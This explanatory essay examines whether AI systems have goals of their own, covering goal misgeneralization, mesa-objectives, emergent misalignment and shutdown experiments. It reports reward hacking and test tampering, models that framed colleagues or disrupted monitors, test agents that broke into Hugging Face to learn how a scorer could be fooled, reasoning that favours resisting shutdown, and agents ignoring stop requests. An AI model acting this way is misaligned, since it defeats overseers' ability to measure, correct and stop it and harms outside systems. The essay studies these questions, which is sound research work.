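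*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's contrast between a bed and its wood to AI systems. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, while the aim of earning a reward or serving a user comes from design, training and deployment. Fourie concludes that an AI system's ends are extrinsic, because an artefact has no inner source of the activity that makes it the kind of artefact it is.

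Jaeger's conclusion combines two claims: that an algorithm's goals come from outside and that it acts on someone's behalf. The computer worm Conficker suggests that the first can be true without the second. It began to spread between Windows computers in 2008 and kept infecting them for years after its unknown creators had apparently lost interest. People wrote its instructions, but by then it was acting on nobody's behalf. This doesn't mean it was acting on its own behalf, because a machine need not act on behalf of anyone, including itself.

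### When a program runs the factory

Jaeger supports his argument by contrasting computers with living cells. Engineers keep software and hardware separate so that one computer can run many programs. In Alan Turing's 1936 mathematical model of a computer, a head reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, and nothing on the tape builds the head. In a cell, the genes carry the instructions for making the enzymes and ribosomes that read them. Even these instructions and the machinery that reads them aren't enough to make a working protein, because a new protein folds into its working shape only in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger concludes that a cell's "software" and "hardware" are inseparable, whereas people can store, erase and reload an algorithm as often as they like.

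The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a copy of one bacterium's genome and transplanted it into a cell of a related species, which grew and divided under the new genome's control. As Nicholson points out, this was far from making a living cell from scratch, because the team needed a living cell to put the genome in. But a program also needs a working computer. The remaining difference is that the genome directed the building of new cells, while a program usually has no part in building computers.

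If a program controlled mines, power stations, chip factories and the robots that repair them all, the chips would run the program and the program would direct the machines that make the chips. Engineers could still copy its code onto a different kind of chip, but nobody outside the system would be supplying the hardware. Jaeger accepts that an algorithm that generated its own hardware would overcome the limitation he describes, though he thinks this is a very distant prospect. So the separation of software from hardware seems to matter because it usually comes with dependence on people, not because it is itself the obstacle.

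Jaeger adds that the algorithm would have to make its hardware according to its own intrinsic goals. This requirement is too strong. If self-manufacture gives a system goals of its own, the system can't be required to have them before it starts making itself. His claim would be easier to defend if he attributed the goals to the whole industrial complex rather than to the program, just as we attribute the need for sugar to a bacterium rather than to its genome.

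He also accepts that a program can imitate self-production. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern that copies itself on a grid of simple simulated cells, and other researchers have written systems whose operations rewrite their own rules. But a simulated cell that builds a simulated membrane does nothing to maintain the computer. The simulated cell could "die" while the computer kept running, as the norns in *Creatures* could.

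### A program that pays its way

Perhaps a system can have goals of its own without manufacturing itself, as long as its existence depends on what it does. Imagine a program that rents space on a server and earns the rent by translating documents. There is no other copy of the program, and the hosting company will delete it if it misses a payment. Unlike Nicholson's thermostat, this program has to keep working to exist.

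Organisms also leave a lot of work to others. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested. But the tapeworm uses that food to build its own body, whereas the translation program builds nothing and only gives people a reason to maintain the computer it runs on.

Moreover, the program is in danger only because of the company's rule. The company could leave the code on a disk at almost no cost, and the code would not decay from not running. Nobody can exempt a starving mouse from its need for food. A tenant who loses her home through a landlord's rule does suffer a real loss, but that is because she needs shelter regardless of the rule.

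I think the translation program shows that a program can have a limited kind of independence without manufacturing itself. Some actions would prolong its existence even if no user wanted it to continue. But this doesn't show that deletion would be bad for the program, so Jaeger and Nicholson can reasonably ask for more.

### Does a goal stay imposed?

A goal that somebody imposed at the start need not remain that person's goal. Nicholson himself says that if biologists engineered a living cell from scratch, it would act on its own behalf "despite its artificial origin", provided that it then maintained and regenerated itself. He can say this because he bases purpose on how a system works now. Jaeger has more difficulty appealing to the fact that an algorithm's goals "ultimately" come from a programmer, because the synthetic cell's goals would ultimately come from a biologist too.

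Jaeger might answer that a programmer fixes much more than a goal. In his terms, an algorithm lives in a "small world", where people have already defined every problem it can meet. An organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading, and it has to work out for itself what is relevant. But a bacterium inherits receptors for certain chemicals rather than working out afresh which ones are relevant, which is why it will swim towards a sugar it can't eat. Language-model agents can also now handle many vague requests. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but he couldn't then cite an inability to handle vague problems as evidence that programs lack goals.

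Fourie's account has a different weakness, because he expects AI systems to pursue things that nobody asked for. He explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, by which building a house requires bricks or a substitute. Similarly, a system trained to plan far ahead and then run where resources are short may have to acquire more resources to reach its goal. The system's developers, the company that deploys it and the people who use it may also impose conflicting ends. Other behaviour may be coincidental, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

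Fourie treats all this as what we should expect of complex artefacts with imposed ends. An imposed end therefore need not be intended, and can be a tendency that everyone involved would like to remove. If so, calling a system's ends imposed mostly means that people were involved in its history, and leaves open whether the system still pursues the ends they gave it.

### The duck, the storm and the sum

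Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causes and effects, so they reject the idea that a goal requires living material. On this view, a goal is a state that leads a system to choose actions likely to bring about some result, and to try something else when those actions fail. A program could have such a state, whatever hardware it runs on. Kolmogorov's thesis about artificial thinking beings was close to this view.

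Rosenblueth and Wiener went further, because they judged purpose by behaviour alone. Nicholson reports their argument that if a mechanical dog behaves like a living one, then to be consistent we must attribute the same kind of purpose to both. Nicholson answers with the example of the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in the eighteenth century. The duck ate grain and later excreted, and it influenced debates about digestion at the French Academy of Sciences. After Vaucanson's death, a close inspection revealed that the grain never reached the other end and that he had loaded fake excrement there before each show.

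The duck is a good reason not to infer an inner process from inputs and outputs. Functionalists can agree, since they care about what happens in between, and nothing in the duck did the job of digesting.

John Searle made the more general objection that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists usually reply that a simulated addition still gives a real sum. This suggests that the answer depends on which part of having a goal we mean. Working out how to get someone to Lisbon is like doing a sum, and a program that finds the best flight has really found it. Keeping a body alive is more like a storm, since simulating the process doesn't keep a body alive. Functionalists therefore have a strong case that a program can pursue a goal, but a weaker one that reaching the goal can be good for the program.

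### Agents with a past

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) takes a middle position. It doesn't require an agent to be alive or conscious, but it does require more than completing tasks unaided. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think every autonomous system starts with goals given by a designer, which can metaphorically be "mother nature", but only agents also form new ones. These new goals depend on the agent's surroundings, what it has learned and done, and the range of actions open to it, which it can extend. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from its companions to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack other things.

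By this standard, a bacterium is not an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that single-celled organisms regulate themselves, but react in ways typical of their kind rather than from what they have learned as individuals. A program might qualify as an agent, which is almost the reverse of Jaeger's view.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil examined two systems from 2023. In one, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used ChatGPT to run the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character began with a paragraph about its job, personality and relationships. The software then recorded what happened to the character, drew general conclusions from the record, and used them to plan its day. When the researchers gave a character called Isabella the idea of holding a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom invited more people. Some of the guests changed their plans to come. Van Lier and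 Muñoz-Gil think a case can be made for calling these characters genuine agents within the simulation, although Park and colleagues made no such claim.

The other system, Coscientist, connected the language model GPT-4 to tools for searching the web, reading manuals, running code and operating laboratory equipment. It carried out real chemical reactions on request, but it started each experiment with no memory of earlier ones. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language-model systems of the time were not yet agents. They thought that a system with a memory like the Smallville characters' and tools like Coscientist's might be an agent if it could also adapt its tools or make new ones. Many language-model systems now keep notes between tasks and write their own tools, so some may already meet these conditions.

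Their account is useful because it allows for a system acquiring goals that nobody gave it. But it covers only where goals come from, not whether they benefit the system. A research assistant program might develop an interest in some obscure reaction through its own experience, yet pursuing that interest might not benefit the program at all.

### Two ways to catch a block

A computer experiment shows how different two systems can be inside when both do a task perfectly. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures, or "animats", in a grid of 16 by 36 squares. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat could move one square sideways at each step. It had to catch blocks of size 1, which the researchers labelled food, and avoid blocks of size 3, which they labelled danger.

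Each animat had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements between them, each either on or off. A sensor switched on whenever a block was above it, at any height, so the animat had to combine signals from several moments to tell whether to catch or avoid the block. The first animats had no connections between their elements. The program then favoured animats that caught and avoided the right blocks, and added random mutations. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 separate populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

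These animats may have contained very little information about the blocks, although an observer would naturally say they were trying to catch the small ones. In a similar task, larger animats with ten hidden elements held only about 0.6 bits of information about features such as size and direction, beyond what their sensors were registering.

The perfect animats also had different kinds of wiring. In six of the 13 populations they had feedback connections, so that some elements influenced each other. In others, signals ran only one way, from the sensors towards the motors. Albantakis compared one animat of each kind by a measure called *integrated information*, written Φ (phi). Roughly, it works like this:

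1. Take a set of elements and work out how much its present state reveals about its possible past and future states.
2. Divide the set into parts and work out how much of this information is lost when the parts no longer affect each other.
3. Find the division that loses the least. That loss is Φ.

In the one-way animat, some part of the network is always unaffected by the rest, so the network can be divided without losing anything and Φ is zero. In the feedback animat, two hidden elements affect each other, so any division between them loses something and the pair has a Φ above zero. The sensors and motors aren't part of this integrated core, because the sensors receive nothing from the other elements and the motors send nothing back.

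Albantakis concludes that only the feedback animat contains an entity that is unified from its own point of view, and that a goal can mean something only to such an entity. She doesn't claim that the feedback animat has goals of its own, which she thinks would require far more internal structure. In a harder task with four block sizes, evolution produced more integrated networks. This suggests that integration makes efficient use of a small number of elements, although she accepts that a large enough one-way network could in principle do any task.

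Her interpretation of Φ depends on a theory of goals, though the finding that equal performance can go with different wiring does not. Φ comes from *integrated information theory*, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, which is one of the most disputed in the field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that, by the theory's formula, a simple arrangement of logic gates could be more conscious than a person if it were big enough. Tononi accepted that even a plain grid of gates could be conscious. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, though some other critics of the theory thought the label unfair.

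Supporters of the theory also hold that Φ depends on physical causes, so a computer that simulates an integrated network need not be integrated itself. The animats existed only in simulation. If the supporters are right, an animat's Φ would belong to a physical circuit built to the same plan, not to the program that simulated it.

Even if the theory is correct, a high Φ would show only that there is a single entity that could have a goal. The researchers set the same goal for both animats, and the "food" they caught did not nourish either of them.

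### Reading goals off behaviour

Other researchers measure a system's goals without looking inside it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use Dennett's view that we may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict what it does. They express a possible goal as a *utility function*, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. They then measure how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing would.

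In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. To avoid counting only perfect performers as goal-directed, MacDermott and colleagues consider predictions for every possible rate of success at getting cheese, from never to always. Here the best one says that the mouse will go towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. They score predictions by the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens:

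0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure shows how strongly the cheese influences the mouse's behaviour, not whether the mouse wants it.

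They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while wind blew it towards a cliff. The agent scored lower when it acted at random more often. It also scored lower when the goal area was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

A measure of this kind could help identify the goal of the torpedo that homes on sound. On runs where a ship is the only source of noise, "reach the ship" and "reach the loudest noise" predict the same turns. If experimenters added a decoy, "reach the loudest noise" would predict the turns better, but they would first have to think of noise as a possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may just mean that the researchers measured the wrong things.

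The opposite problem affects language models. If we count a model's own words as the outcome, we can always invent a goal of writing exactly those words, so any model that always gives the same answer to the same input gets the highest possible score. Researchers have to look instead at the effects of the words, such as whether a user ends up with a flight. A system's score may also change in new surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions, or working out what algorithm a network has learned, might distinguish a system's real goals from ones that merely fitted its behaviour so far.

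The score doesn't depend on where the goal came from or who benefits from it, so a clockwork mouse would score the same as a hungry real mouse if it made the same choices.

Suppose a flight-booking agent avoids anything that would end its session, even after it has booked the flight. A behavioural test might show that "keep running" predicts its actions better than "book the flight" does. Examining the network might reveal what produces the tendency and whether to expect it elsewhere. To find out whether the agent gains anything by running, we would also need to know what its activity does to keep it in existence, which depends as much on the servers, the electricity and whoever pays for them as on the code.

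## How does a trained AI system come by its goals?

If a flight-booking agent learned to avoid ending its session, no line of its code would specify this behavior, and its developers might be surprised by it. The manufacturer of a thermostat decides what the device should do and builds a part to do it. The developers of a language model instead choose text, examples and scores, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output improves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown" through training, unlike normal software. The designer therefore supplies a training procedure that may produce a goal, rather than supplying the goal directly.

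### What people specify and what they leave open

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people and much of it about people who want things. Developers specify the text and how to score the predictions, but not what the model has to learn in order to predict well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants. Representing these goals doesn't make them the model's own, just as a novelist can invent a murderer without wanting to kill. But because the model has learned to represent such goals, later training can draw on almost any goal that people have written about.

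Developers next train the model on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. These data show which answers are better but not why. If people keep choosing answers that admit uncertainty, the model could become more honest or just better at sounding modest, and both would earn the same approval.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks, in which a program usually scores the result, for example by running tests on code the model has written. Developers specify what earns a high score and leave the method open, because they want the model to find solutions they haven't thought of. Some of these solutions are cheats, such as altering the tests instead of fixing the code. Anthropic has used the term "specification gaming" for satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit. When a model does this to get a high score, researchers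 now usually call it *reward hacking*.

Finally, a user asks the finished model for a flight to Lisbon. The user names a task but gives almost no indication of how far the model should go to complete it, and training affects how much weight the model gives the request. Stating limits explicitly doesn't always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning.

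### The coin at the end of the level

A system trained with a reward does not necessarily want the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the system, which may never receive it as an input, and after training there may be no reward at all. The system keeps whatever tendency earned reward during training, and several different tendencies may have earned it equally well.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent, which saw only the pixels on the screen, learned to get there reliably.

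The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It was using its skill to reach the wrong place, which is different from getting confused in new surroundings. During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the *intended objective* and what the agent appears to pursue its *behavioural objective*.

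An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could just be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Small changes in training can strongly affect which goal a system learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The 2023 follow-up also reports a training method that taught an agent to seek the coin without any reward information from the new levels. But varying the coin's position works only if somebody foresees that its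 position could be a problem, which is easy in a small game and much harder with a language model.

Even in CoinRun, the learned goal is hard to identify exactly. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end, though further experiments favoured "go right". The part of the agent that chose its actions had learned a direction as a substitute for the coin, while the part that predicted future reward had learned a location.

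In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and it needed a key for each chest. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing. It was now pursuing keys as if they were an end in themselves rather than a means of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this to people, who tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they leave.

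### Inner and outer goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already described how this could happen. It distinguished a system's purpose, which is what it was optimised to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't pursue this. Its designer did the optimising, by considering possible shapes and choosing one that worked.

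Hubinger and colleagues thought that many trained networks are like the bottle cap, but that a network could also learn to search through plans and pick those that score well by some standard of its own. This standard is the network's *inner goal*, which they call the "mesa-objective". The *outer goal*, or "base objective", is the standard the training algorithm uses to adjust the network.

Training can therefore go wrong in two ways. The outer goal may not match what the developers want, as when a score for passing tests also rewards tampering with them. The inner goal may also differ from the outer one. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, as intended, but it still learned to go right.

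The CoinRun agent may not have had an inner goal in this strict sense. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches among options using an objective it explicitly represents, and the agent may just have learned to press "right" whenever the way was clear. We can't tell which from its behaviour alone. Either way, it had a learned goal in the looser sense, because it pursued moving to the right.

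An inner goal is one that a network represents and uses. It is not necessarily intrinsic, because this definition leaves open where the goal came from and whether reaching it benefits the network.

### Characters from the training text

Language models may get goals from the people and characters in their training text, a source the CoinRun agent didn't have. In an account published by Anthropic, Marks and colleagues think that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the goals users encounter are mostly the Assistant's.

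In one test, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which said that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and had the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this. The test doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal beforehand, because the researchers had already put the idea of one into the text. It does suggest that when a story calls for a goal, the model takes one from the writing about AI it saw earlier in training.

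Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, although the code had nothing to do with either. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a person. The same code doesn't have this effect when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it is then just following instructions. Since the code is the same in both cases, the difference must come from what it implies about its writer.

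Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They leave open whether the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant as a means to them, or has no aims and is more like a computer running a simulation. If their account is even partly right, though, some of a model's goals come from people who were writing about something else and didn't know they were helping to train a model.

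### When cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on training tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking on Anthropic's training tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders can't inspect the company's training, so Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result with openly available models.

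The three researchers, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, gave the models difficult programming problems with loopholes that let a wrong solution pass. In one version they described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. Solutions that passed through a loophole still earned a reward, and in most runs the models learned to cheat despite the instruction.

Other misbehaviour followed, but unevenly. In a second version, the models learned about the loopholes from made-up documents. One of these models, the small Olmo 7B, framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test but disrupted a monitoring system in only 4% of trials in another. A comparison model trained without loopholes also misbehaved slightly more after training, so cheating may not account for the whole increase. In the version with the instruction not to cheat, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, misbehaved hardly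 any more than before.

The idea that models take on characters could explain why cheating spreads to other behaviour, since someone who cheats against instructions may do other bad things too. It doesn't explain why one model is much more willing to frame a colleague than to disrupt a monitor. Golechha and colleagues suggest that bigger models, or loopholes that are harder to memorise, might give more consistent results.

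### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first explained that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read the agents' written reasoning and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

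Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents had already worked out the answers the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check how they had found them. OpenAI had apparently set up no such check. If it had, more answers would have been little use, but knowing how the scorer worked might have helped the agents fool it.

METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough, because METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives.

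The agents wanted to understand the scorer in order to pass, so understanding it was an instrumental goal. Passing looks more like a final goal. An agent that cared about the task as OpenAI meant it would have had good reason to report that the task was impossible, but faking a success makes sense for an agent that wants the mark. The CoinRun agent ignored what had earned the reward and pursued something that used to accompany it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued the mark itself and neglected the work it was supposed to measure. Training that rewards high marks could produce this tendency, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

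A wish to pass also cannot explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, and 21 of the 100 mentioned helping their peers or the group. At least one reasoned that it had almost no chance of passing anyway, so it was giving up little. Others may have been acting like the loyal colleagues in the text that models learn from, though nobody has shown this.

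Anthropic's models also broke into real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later assessed its own models and found that they were reckless and tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, but it found no goals beyond the exercises it had given them. METR has agreed to investigate independently. If Anthropic's assessment is right, the goal in these cases came from the instructions, and training had failed to teach the models when to stop.

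### Training compared with natural selection

Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, yet people sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues used this example to illustrate how an inner goal can differ from an outer one, but warned that the analogy would fail under close scrutiny. Marks and colleagues also describe language model training as quite unlike biological evolution.

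Natural selection works on a population, whereas training usually works on a single network. The training algorithm repeatedly calculates how to change the network's numbers so that it does slightly better. But both processes favour whatever worked in past conditions, so both can produce tendencies that go wrong in new ones. If we extend the selected-effect theory to training, the function of the CoinRun agent's running was to reach the coin, just as the function of a frog's snap is to catch flies. By that standard, the agent that ran past the coin failed, even though it achieved the goal it had learned to pursue.

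A second difference is that survival isn't normally at stake in training. Bacteria that found no food died, while a network that scores badly is adjusted by the algorithm and training continues. The character in CoinRun can die, but this doesn't damage the network that controls it. Although developers do discard poor models, a model they keep doesn't repair or feed itself by scoring well. Natural selection could not keep favouring goals that stopped organisms from surviving to reproduce. But training can produce goals unrelated to the system's upkeep, so if a model resists being shut down, we can't assume it does so for the reason an animal would.

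The two processes also differ in whether anyone intends the outcome. Nobody intended bacteria to swim towards sugar, but developers intend something when they train a model. In this respect training is more like breeding, though breeders also get results they didn't choose. People bred border collies to herd sheep, which helps to explain why some of them chase cars, but no breeder wanted that.

### Whose goal is it?

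People chose the levels, reward and algorithm that gave the CoinRun agent its goal of going right, so the goal's source was outside the agent. But nobody chose the goal itself, whereas the owner of Dennett's robot chose the robot's ultimate goal. If a goal is extrinsic whenever its cause lies outside the system, then going right is extrinsic, and the bacterium's goal may be too, depending on whether natural selection counts as an outside cause. If a goal is extrinsic only when somebody chose it, neither goal is extrinsic.

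The goal of reaching the wall doesn't seem to have a *beneficiary*, since reaching it helps neither the agent nor anyone who wants the coin. The goal of passing the test in the Hugging Face case was similar. Faked passes would have spoiled the accurate measurement OpenAI wanted, and nobody has shown that a pass would have benefited the agents.

Going right is a *final* goal as far as anyone can tell, since the agent doesn't do it in order to get anything else. But a thermostat's goal of 20 degrees is also final, so finality doesn't make the goal the agent's own.

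An unwanted learned goal is therefore extrinsic only in the weak sense that something outside the system caused it. It is neither intrinsic nor extrinsic if we classify goals by whose good they serve.

A goal that nobody intended may still not be the system's own. The CoinRun agent's goal belongs to it in the sense that anyone who wants to predict the agent has to study what its network learned, not what its trainers intended. But a thermostat with a faulty dial might hold a room at 30 degrees when nobody wants it to, and we wouldn't say that 30 degrees had become the thermostat's own goal in the way that finding sugar is the bacterium's. The collie that chases cars differs from both machines because it has a body to keep alive, so the habit can be bad for the dog as well as inconvenient for its owner.

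## Do AI systems protect their own existence, and why would they?

A collie descends from dogs that lived long enough to breed, and it has inherited their fear of danger. Machines have no such ancestors. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that machines therefore have no survival instinct to make them turn on us. Their argument runs roughly like this:

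1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and use it in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured ancestors that did.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.
4. So an AI system's intelligence will serve whatever goals people set for it.

Zador and LeCun were mainly arguing against stories in which a clever machine tries to rule the world. Intelligence doesn't have to come with a wish to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Boudry takes a similar view in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* and again compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals.

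There is a good case that AI systems won't inherit a survival instinct as animals do. But an AI system could still protect itself as a means to a goal that people gave it. It could also pick up the habit from human writing, because the people who wrote it did inherit the instinct.

### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in 2008 how self-protection could be a means to almost any goal. A robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He claimed that some things, supposedly including staying in existence, help an agent to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad, 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*).

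Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, uses the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Russell put this to LeCun in an online debate that followed the 2019 article. LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the robot has brought the coffee, and that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. His answer is fair, but in giving it he concedes that the robot has a reason to resist being switched off until the coffee arrives. Even so, the robot would be staying on only to fetch the coffee, which is its owner's goal.

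### Ten days' work

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day for 10 days, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off after day 3. If it does nothing about this, it earns 3 units for certain and has an even chance of earning 7 more, so it can expect

3 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5 units.

If the agent can rule out the shutdown by giving up one day's earnings at the start, it will earn 9 units. An agent that wants as many units as possible will therefore prevent the shutdown, even though it places no value on its own existence. It would give up to 3.5 units to do so.

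The result depends on some assumptions that are easy to miss. The table changes them one at a time.

| What changes | Expected units if it allows the shutdown | Expected units if it prevents the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 9 |
| The work is finished after day 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A replacement takes over and earns as much | 10 | 9 |
| The agent loses 3 units for interfering | 6.5 | 6 |
| People switch it off only if its later work would lose 1 unit a day | 6.5 | 2 |

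With any one of these changes, the agent does better to let people switch it off. The replacement can be less productive than the agent, as long as it earns more than about 0.71 units a day. But this assumes the agent wants the units earned, whoever earns them. If it counts only the units it earns itself, the replacement's work is worth nothing to it, and it will still prevent the shutdown. A small difference in how designers define a goal, or in what an agent learns from its training, can therefore determine whether it protects itself.

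The last row is close to one of Thorstad's objections. People usually have a reason for switching a machine off, so an agent that cares about the results of its work should treat a request to stop as evidence that something is going wrong. An agent can also care about the request itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop.

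The example also assumes that the agent plans ahead, knows about the shutdown and can act to prevent it. The thermostat has no reason to avoid being switched off, because it doesn't represent the future.

### How many goals favour staying on?

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 that seems to support Omohundro. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and each state has a reward. Suppose that switching off leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent reach any one of nine others. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten states, only a tenth give the highest reward to being off. In the rest, an agent that cares enough about the long run does best to stay on. More generally, the theorem implies that if staying on keeps more final outcomes open than switching off does, staying on is the best policy for most ways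 of assigning rewards.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked a similar question about an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality would bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its present desires intact, or give it more choices later. The last of these biases is close to Turner's result. But Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation. Random desires can be about anything, and many could be satisfied just as well after the agent was gone. He thought the biases he did find gave Bostrom's fears weak support at best.

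Both results are about goals in general, whereas developers train AI systems towards particular goals. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár tried to account for training. They assumed that training settles an agent's goals for situations it has met, and that all goals consistent with the training are equally likely in new situations. Thorstad thinks this is implausible, since someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one before. The CoinRun agent shows that an agent can carry the wrong lesson into new situations, but its goal of going right was not a random choice among all possible goals.

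Thorstad also points out that an agent may have many goals, including respecting people's wishes, and that staying switched on may help with one goal but interfere with another. The argument from Omohundro to Russell therefore gives a reason to expect self-protection from an agent whose only goal is to finish a task. Experiments have to show how closely real agents resemble this.

### Stop requests in the middle of a task

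*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent of the large experiments, took recordings of AI agents doing programming work and inserted a message telling the agent to stop. Some messages were plain instructions. Others said that there was an emergency elsewhere, that the task had been cancelled, or that the agent had used 95% of its budget. The agent could check a digital signature to find out whether the message came from its authorised operator. It could then stop, ask for a delay, refuse or keep working.

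The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, trying each of six messages at ten different points, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agents nearly always stopped. They failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers' work. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never went above 0.3%.

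Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's went from zero to 23%. This may not have been self-protection, because a message that arrives mid-task could come from an outsider, in which case the agent should ignore it. To test whether agents ignore such messages, the researchers also planted stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

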